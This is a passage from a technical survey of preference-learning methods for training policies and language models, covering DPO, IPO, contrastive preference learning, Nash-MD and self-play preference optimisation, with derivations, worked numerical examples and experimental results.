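If judges compare single trajectories, the gamble wins 48% of its duels with middle in both cases, so Sign-SZPO moves towards middle both times, which is wrong in the first case. The gap of 0.05 is below the limit of distinguishability, so this doesn't violate the theorem.

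With batches of three, the gamble wins 50.6% of the time if middle is worth 0.55 and 48% if it is worth 0.67. The votes now differ between the two cases, and the majority favors the better policy in each. The judge supplies the extra information, because they have to know whether two tops and a bottom are better on average than three middles. Wang and colleagues proved their result for comparisons of single trajectories, which don't require this judgment. Sign-SZPO therefore doesn't need the designer to know the link, but it needs the judge to be able to average. It is also guaranteed only to find a policy near a stationary point, which may not be the optimum.

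### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying compared the methods on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots, with policies of about 6,000 parameters. In each of 1,000 updates, the algorithms ran one pair of trajectories and 101 simulated judges compared it. The judges followed a logistic link in half the experiments and a linear one in the other half. Every method that uses a link function assumed the logistic one. The table gives average returns over 50 runs:

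| | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The evolution strategy also perturbs the policy, but simply keeps whichever version the judges prefer.

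ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its link was right, but worse when its link was wrong. On HalfCheetah, ZPG's return fell by 388 points with the wrong link, while Sign-SZPO's fell by only 47. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still recovers the correct sign of each value difference under the wrong link but takes steps of the wrong size. That is plausible for these robots, whose movements are almost deterministic, but the example with the linear link showed that it isn't true in general. In a version of GridWorld with random disturbances, ZPG with the wrong link ended with about the same return as Sign-SZPO but took much longer to reach it.

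PPO's poor results are weak evidence against reward models. Zhang and Ying fitted the model once, to trajectories collected before policy training began, and these contained little information about the behaviour PPO later learned. The policy came to score well under the model, but its true return fell below its starting value.

A full run of ZPG or Sign-SZPO took about 100,000 judgements here, compared with a billion in the first GridWorld test, even though the policy had 60 times as many parameters. It helped that the robots move almost deterministically, so one pair of trajectories is enough to compare two policies, and that every method started from a policy trained to imitate an expert. The eighth power of $d$ in ZPG's bound is therefore far too pessimistic for tasks like these. Zhang and Ying leave tests with human judges and language models to future work. At ten seconds per judgement,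 100,000 judgements would take people about 280 hours, and they would have to answer between updates, since each comparison involves the current policy.

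## Training the policy directly on preference pairs

ZPG and Sign-SZPO need new judgements after every update. Developers of language models often have a fixed set of comparisons instead, which people made before training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy on these pairs much like a classifier, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

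### A whole response as one action

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) describes this task as an offline contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as a single action. "Offline" means that the learner, unlike a dueling-bandit algorithm, can't choose which responses people compare.

A policy that writes one token at a time fits this description because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

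$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Nothing random happens between choosing one token and choosing the next, so the chosen tokens determine the response.

A preference between two whole responses doesn't show which part of either one made it better or worse. If a person rejects an answer because of one false sentence, DPO pushes down the probability of every token in that answer with the same weight. Only other comparisons can show that the remaining sentences were fine.

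Comparing single responses also ignores what happens later in the conversation. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that people usually talk to a language model over several turns. A clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer but lead to a better conversation.

### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Rafailov and colleagues start with the objective of the standard pipeline. For one prompt $x$, it is

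$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the best one has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the formula, solve it for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

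$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, B's reward is one point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies B's weight relative to A's by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the best policy gives B 65% of the time.

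A designer can't easily use this formula to build the policy, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also works in reverse, as a way to read the reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and dropping $Z(x)$ gives the *implicit reward*:

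$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO uses it as the score in the usual loss for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the example, the implicit reward is 0.59 for B and −0.41 for A. The difference is 1, so the policy predicts that people choose B 73% of the time.

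Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The step is larger the worse the implicit reward ranks the pair. The pair has a weight of 0.88 if the loser's implicit reward is two points higher than the winner's, and 0.12 if it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

The DPO paper also proves that the substitution doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn, because every Bradley-Terry reward is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. DPO therefore removes the reward network and the stage that trains it, but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

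The distortions described earlier also occur in DPO. Azar and colleagues show that DPO and standard RLHF have the same optimal policy on the same comparisons if a best-fitting reward exists, even when no Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons exactly. With a uniform reference policy, for example, the number of times each pair appears in the data can decide whether DPO favours the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner.

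### Why chance breaks the derivation

Zhang and Ying point out that DPO's formula holds only if actions have predictable results. To see why, let $V^*(s)$ be the most that a policy can still earn from state $s$, after subtracting the KL penalty. The total reward of a trajectory is then

$$r(\tau) = V^*(s_1) + \beta\sum_h \log\frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + \sum_h \big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{h+1})]\big)$$

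The first term is the value of the starting state, which cancels if both trajectories start in the same state. The second measures the quality of the decisions. The third measures luck, meaning how much better each new state was than expected. The luck term is zero when state transitions are deterministic, so DPO then works for sequences of tokens as well as for single actions. If transitions are random, the two trajectories usually differ in luck, and the DPO loss has no term for this.

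In the earlier choice between a gamble and a certain reward, the policy gives the gamble the same probability whether or not it pays off, so the gamble's implicit reward is also the same in both cases. DPO can only match the gamble's overall win rate. With a Bradley-Terry judge, it learns a lead of 0.11 instead of 0.81, the same error that pooling the votes would cause in ZPG. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy chooses the gamble 55% of the time instead of 83%. With the earlier, more sensitive judge, under whom the gamble usually loses, DPO would move the policy towards the worse action.

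This problem doesn't arise within a single response, but it does in a conversation, because the user's next message is partly unpredictable.

### IPO and pairs that always go one way

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the objective to avoid hidden scores. Azar and colleagues consider the family

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

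where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the objective of RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the win probability itself.

Log-odds heavily weight wins that are already almost certain. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A response that always wins has infinite log-odds, so no finite penalty can keep the policy near the reference.

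The table shows the effect for two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. Each entry is the probability that the best policy gives to the first response. DPO and IPO have different values of $\beta$ because they measure improvement on different scales. These values make the two methods nearly agree when preferences are close to even.

| Share of labels favouring the first response | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 2.5 |
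|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 51% | 51% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 53% | 53% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 57% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 61% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 55% |

The case in the last row is common in practice. If only one person judges each pair, every pair has unanimous labels. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, the dataset still records the opposite preference one time in five, and the DPO optimum for this pair alone then gives the first response zero probability. In practice, training stops before reaching that optimum, and a network can't fit every pair separately.

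Azar and colleagues suggest that training a separate reward model accidentally gives some protection against overfitting to unanimous preference labels. These labels imply an infinite reward gap between two responses, but the model learns a finite one, partly because designers regularise it, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

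IPO's loss gives each pair a finite target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the policy to raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by $1/(2\beta)$ compared with the reference policy, and no further. If people disagree about a pair, some labels favour one response and some favour the other. With an 80–20 split, the loss is lowest when the more popular response's relative log-probability rises by $0.3/\beta$.

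Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one comparison of each pair. When one response won both of its comparisons, DPO moved all the probability to it for every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They left tests on language models to future work.

### What IPO still assumes

IPO doesn't need a hidden score, but it still ranks responses by a single number, their average win rate against $\mu$. The best response under this ranking is therefore a kind of Borda winner, with opponents drawn from $\mu$.

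A Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\mu$. With unlimited data of this kind, DPO and IPO give the same ranking of which responses should gain the most relative to the reference policy, and differ only in the size of the gains. IPO is therefore mainly a remedy for overfitting, and it affects whose preferences win less than its weaker assumptions suggest.

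Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses in which IPO and DPO pick different ones. The first three beat each other in a cycle, with one beating another 99% of the time, and the fourth beats each of the three 75% of the time. According to the paper, IPO picks the fourth response, while DPO picks the first because of the 99% win. The published probabilities don't explain this difference. If comparing a response with itself counts as a tie, the fourth has an average win rate of 69% and the first about 50%, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of each comparison also ranks the fourth highest. The difference probably comes from some detail of the sampling or training.

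The fixed pool of opponents matters most when preferences are circular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the dataset consists mostly of A. IPO then favours C, although B beats C. One remedy is to draw the opponents from the current policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding an equilibrium between two policies.

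IPO also assumes that the dataset covers every response the reference policy might give. If people compare only the first two of three responses, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but the third can have almost any probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related criticism that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses. Both could become a thousand times less likely without changing the loss.

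*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can fit its training objective perfectly and still make the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to produce the rejected response and $\beta = 1$, a policy with zero IPO loss is still six times as likely to produce it. This happens because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. A developer who expects training to reverse every bad ranking needs a smaller $\beta$ or a better reference policy.

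### Judging decisions instead of total reward

Contrastive preference learning, the method of Hejna and colleagues, also trains the policy directly, but it assumes that people's preferences are based on regret. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did in their delivery game. In the equation for $r(\tau)$ above, this assumption roughly means that people judge only the decisions, not the value of the starting state or luck. The method can therefore use clips that start in different states, and its derivation still holds when results are random. However, it requires people to overlook lucky outcomes, which may be difficult.

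The *advantage* $A^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the value of acting optimally from there. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Hejna and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the reward, with strength $\alpha$. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

so the policy can stand in for the advantage. The learner gives each clip the score

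$$S(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and puts the difference between two scores through the logistic function, as DPO does. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. If each clip has one step and both start in the same state, the method reduces to DPO once it includes a reference policy.

Suppose a delivery van's policy chooses the correct direction 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting, a clip with three correct moves scores 3.3 points higher than one with three wrong moves, so the policy predicts that people choose the first clip 96% of the time.

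Using probabilities as scores also rules out the constant shift in reward that could make the van drive back and forth forever. The policy's probabilities must add up to one in every state, so the learner can't raise all the scores by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, and that it is the right policy given unlimited data from judges whose choices follow the model.

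With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing clip's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With this change, raising the probability of the actions in both clips reduces the loss, which keeps the policy closer to the data.

The main experiment on contrastive preference learning used six tasks with a simulated robot arm. The data for each task came from 2,500 episodes of a policy that succeeded about half the time. These were cut into clips of 64 steps, and pairs of clips were labelled by estimated regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then trains a policy offline. When both methods received the robot's state and had one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When they received images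 instead, the two did about equally well with this many labels, but contrastive preference learning did better on four tasks and equally well on one when every pair of clips was labelled.

With image inputs, training the policy directly on preference pairs also took less time than P-IQL (10.2 hours instead of 16.5) and used fewer parameters (2.1 million instead of 9.6 million), because P-IQL has to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

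The labels in this experiment came from the preference model that contrastive preference learning assumes, so the results are weak evidence on whether people judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues also tested the method with 100 or 500 human preferences on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. On one hopping dataset it scored 109, against 87 and 89 for two methods with reward models. On one walking dataset it scored 48, against 72 and 77. They suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that didn't match the regret model. Before training the policy, they trained a network to predict human choices between whole clips and used it to label many more pairs. The method without a reward model therefore relied on a fitted model of preferences when human labels were scarce.

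The learner must also know how much the judge discounts later steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of the method whose KL penalty makes it more similar to DPO.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A fixed dataset provides little information about responses unlike those in it. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if their data cover the responses of every possible policy. Methods that generate new responses during training have the same guarantee if the data cover just the best policy's responses.

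Iterative DPO collects new comparisons during training. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge marks the preferred response in each pair, and DPO updates the policy on these comparisons. But the policy may never generate a good kind of response if it currently assigns that kind a low probability.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the log-probability of certain sampled responses. This encourages exploration because, in the formula for the reward, a lower $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ at a fixed $r(x,y)$ means a higher $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the value of the best policy. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the learner therefore favours one that implies better responses are still to be found. RUCB uses the same optimism, but this method does not need a separate count or uncertainty bonus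 for every response.

In a preliminary test on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, this method beat iterative DPO on chat benchmarks and most academic ones. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on four times as much data. A trained preference model supplied the judgements, so the test doesn't show how many human labels the method would save. Zhang and Ying note that the method, like DPO, is restricted to tasks without random transitions.

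A designer can also treat language model training explicitly as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner updates its estimates after every duel. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* takes this approach and uses a reward model to choose which responses to compare. As in other dueling bandits, the learner should keep regret low if live users judge the responses, but it can explore more freely if the judges are paid annotators.

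Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, use random draws like those of Double Thompson Sampling in tasks with many steps. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over *action-value functions*, which give the expected future reward of each action in each state. A draw from this distribution determines a policy, and a judge compares one of its trajectories with one from an older policy. The new policy explores, and the older one serves as a reasonably good baseline for the comparison.

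Feng and Fu prove that the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. The algorithm has no separate reward model, but its value functions imply a reward for every step. The proof assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards and that the link function is known.

The bound also contains a power of $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the link's smallest slope. The paper gives $\kappa = 2$ for the logistic link, but that link's slope is never above 0.25, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two trajectories of five steps can differ by five points, and $\kappa$ is about 150. With ten steps it is about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for long tasks than the square root suggests.

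### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In the standard pipeline, a policy can keep gaining reward while its responses get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second model to imitate it. Optimizing the policy too far for the second model's score could lower the score it received from the first.

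DPO has a problem similar to reward model overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a different loss), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

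As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with fitted constants $a$ and $b$ described the win rates well. Gao and colleagues had found the same form for explicit reward models. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the similarity doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause.

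With a weak penalty, the policies often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and showed little or none with the largest model. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target makes the penalty more effective.

The decline in summary quality is hard to notice during training because, among models of the same size, it had no clear relation to the accuracy of the implicit reward. A developer therefore has to test the policy's own responses to know when to stop. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, although longer responses are a common way to exploit human preferences.

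Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to the many responses that nobody compares. Suppose one person prefers the first of three responses to the second, another person prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the remaining 98% on the third. In a small artificial task with one comparison between two sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

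An explicit reward model can also be wrong about unseen responses, but the standard pipeline generates responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, which gives it some chance to correct a policy that moves too far from the reference policy. Offline DPO doesn't sample responses from the policy during training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) similarly argue that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training.

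HyPO is a hybrid method that keeps DPO's loss on the fixed comparisons but adds a KL penalty measured on responses from the current policy. The learner can then detect a move towards responses outside those comparisons without asking people for more judgements, though the penalty doesn't measure whether those responses are any good.

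## Treating preference as a game when no score exists

IPO ranks responses by how often they beat a fixed pool of opponents, so if preferences are circular, the top-ranked response depends on the pool. A policy that does well against every opponent would avoid this problem. Finding one is like solving a game in which two players each submit an option and the player whose option a judge picks wins. Defining the game requires only the probability that the judge picks one option over another, without assuming that each option has a hidden score.

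### The von Neumann winner

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A player who always submits the same option gives the opponent an easy reply, because each option loses to one of the others. But the player can also choose at random, submitting A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Counting a duel between two copies of the same option as half a win, this mixture does equally well against everything:

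| Opponent's option | Mixture's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| A | (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 = 0.5 |
| B | (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 0.5 |
| C | (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.5 |

No option beats the mixture more than half the time, so no other mixture can either. This makes it the von Neumann winner. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an option drawn from $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$, the von Neumann winner is

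$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.1 between B and C, 0.2 between C and A, and 0.4 between A and B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 1:2:4. A gets the smallest probability although it has the highest average win rate, 60% against 55% for C and 35% for B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank A first, and a policy that always chose A would lose to C 70% of the time.

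Every table of preferences has a von Neumann winner. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in games of this kind, a player who can randomise loses nothing by announcing the mixture in advance. The player who hears the announcement can always copy it and win half the time. Since announcing first is no disadvantage, the player who announces must also have a mixture that wins at least half the time against any reply.

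*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" and points out that any Condorcet winner is the only von Neumann winner. It also criticises the Borda and Copeland winners for being sensitive to duplicates. If a second copy of C is added to the example, A faces C twice and its average falls to 50%, while C's is now 53%. C replaces A as the Borda winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner only splits C's probability of 4/7 between the two copies. This matters when the options are policies, because many policies in a large class may behave identically.

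The von Neumann winner does still depend on which options are available. Without B, the solution is always to play C.

### From voting theory to contextual duels

Voting theorists had the idea long before, under the name *maximal lotteries*, and Wang and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. The voters' pairwise choices define the game, and the result is a lottery over candidates. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that no other rule meets two consistency conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. The second, roughly, is that replacing one candidate with several similar ones doesn't change the other candidates' chances.

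Dudík and colleagues applied the idea to contextual dueling bandits, where preferences can change with the user or the query. They treat each policy as an option in a very large game, in which one policy beats another if its choices win more than half of the duels between them across contexts. The solution is a random mixture of policies.

Their first algorithm is a version of Sparring that runs two copies of a contextual bandit algorithm against each other. With $K$ options and $N$ policies, regret over $T$ rounds grows at most as

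$$\sqrt{K\,T\,\ln(N/\delta)}$$

Here regret measures how much better the best single policy would have done against the options the algorithm chose. An ordinary dueling bandit that treated every policy as an arm would have regret at least proportional to the number of policies, $N$, so logarithmic dependence on $N$ is a large improvement. But the algorithm stores a weight for every policy, which is impractical if $N$ is very large.

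Two further algorithms avoid this list by using a standard classifier to search for good policies. They start with duels between random pairs of options, and need about $(K^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(N/\delta)$ of them to find a mixture of policies that no policy beats more than $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$ of the time. With ten options, a million policies, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 170,000 duels, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of policies adds only about 7,000. The bounds for the same case allow more than $10^{11}$ calls to the classifier, so computation is the harder part.

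### Two copies of the environment

For tasks with many steps, Wang and colleagues construct a game from two copies of the environment. Each player acts in one copy and cannot observe the other. When both episodes end, a judge compares the two trajectories, and this comparison is the only link between the copies. An equilibrium policy of this game is a von Neumann winner of the original task.

The game is easier to solve if the judge looks only at the final states, as when a person compares two rooms after robots have tidied them. Each episode then has three steps:

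1. Both players run their current policies, each in its own copy.
2. The judge compares the final states. The winner gets a reward of 1 at the last step and the loser gets 0. No other step has a reward.
3. Each player updates its policy with an algorithm for *adversarial* rewards, which can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that the same final state always has the same expected reward. In a preference game, a final state such as a tidy room may win comparisons early in training but lose them later, because the opponent has improved.

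If the regret of each player's algorithm grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of comparisons needed is at most about

$$\frac{S^2 A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. With 20 states, three actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 15 million. The corresponding formula for PEPS, which assumes that better policies win their duels, gives 150,000. The two aren't strictly comparable, since $\varepsilon$ measures a shortfall in value for PEPS and a win rate here, and both are upper bounds. For larger tasks that $d$ features can describe, the bound is $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 128.

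If the judge considers the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use a different algorithm that searches for plausible models of both the environment and the preferences. They claim computational efficiency only for the final-state version. A language model always meets the final-state condition because its final state contains the whole response, but it has far too many states for the first bound to be useful.

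### Nash-MD

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt the game to language models. They first train a *preference model*, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. It takes the place of the reward model but doesn't have to give either response a score. They then look for an equilibrium of the game in which the first player maximises, and the second minimises,

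$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each player thus incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

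Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of *mirror descent*, a method that updates probabilities by multiplying them. When there are few enough responses to list, each update has three steps:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:
$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$$
2. Find the win rate $w(y)$ of every response $y$ against this opponent.
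3. Set the new policy to $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta w(y)}$, which favours responses with high win rates.

The learning rate $\eta$ starts at $1/\beta$ and falls over time. In the earlier cycle, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three options equal probability, the first opponent is the reference policy itself. A does best against it, so the first update gives a policy that plays A 52% of the time, B 10% and C 38%. The next opponent plays A more often, which favours C, and the second update gives 42%, 9% and 49% for A, B and C. The probabilities eventually settle at 28%, 20% and 52%.

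This differs from the von Neumann winner because of the penalty, and C beats it 54% of the time. A weaker penalty would reduce this disadvantage but also weaken the guarantee on speed. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

after $T$ updates. To guarantee a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates with $\beta = 0.1$ and 8 million with $\beta = 0.01$. The bound is very loose in this example, where the divergence is already about 0.05 after three updates.

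The bound applies to the latest policy. Many methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing many versions of a language model takes a lot of memory.

With a language model, the learner can't calculate every win rate, so it draws one response from the current policy and one from the opponent. The preference model estimates the first response's chance of winning. If this chance exceeds one half by more than the penalty, the update makes that response more likely. The learner generates the opponent's response by averaging the two models' predictions for each token. This isn't quite the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for future work.

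They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. In each run, the policy played against a fixed mixture of itself and the reference policy, which was the starting model. The policy plays only against itself when the reference policy has no weight, as in the online version of IPO, and only against the starting model when the reference policy has full weight.

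| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat every other model in the experiment. The policy that trained only against the starting model did worst, even against that model. Six of these policies had nearly the same win rate against the starting model, but their win rates against the RLHF model differed by up to 16 points, so a single weak opponent is a poor test.

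The lead over RLHF is less informative. Munos and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because RLHF used a reward model and the other method used a preference model, and the quality of each model affects the result. They also didn't tune the methods extensively.

### Self-play preference optimisation

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a player in such a game doesn't need a separate opponent. Suppose two copies of the same learning algorithm start with the same policy and play each other. Because the game is symmetric, both get the same feedback and make the same update, so their policies stay identical. One policy can therefore play both sides. This halves the memory needed and avoids training two networks against each other, which is often unstable.

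In their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), a trajectory's reward is its win rate against others from the same policy. The practical version repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy to produce a trajectory.
2. Compare it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically ten.
3. Average the results, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.
4. Divide this number equally among the steps of the trajectory, and give the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.
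5. Add the new trajectory to the queue and remove the oldest.

A 20-step trajectory that wins seven of its ten comparisons gets a total reward of 0.4, or 0.02 per step. With a language model, a designer could generate four responses to the same prompt and compare each with the other three.

The reward here depends on the current policy and is not an estimate of a hidden score. The same trajectory therefore gets a lower reward as the policy improves. In the running example, A has the highest reward while the policy plays all three options equally, but a lower reward than C once the policy plays A often.

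Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies approaches a von Neumann winner. The remaining gap usually shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, but it can shrink as $1/T$ if one policy clearly beats all the others. The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data rather than the average used in the theory.

In experiments, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly in small games with three options and circular preferences. It also trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences that favour positions slightly further round a circle, so that every position loses to another. During training, the robot moved in full circles, as the symmetry of the preferences suggests it should.

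On standard robot tasks where the judge preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as fast as a method that kept refitting a reward model. It also tolerated more wrong labels, performing as well as the reward-model method at error rates about ten percentage points higher on average. SPO still learned successfully when each label had a 30% chance of being wrong, a rate at which two independent judges would disagree 42% of the time.

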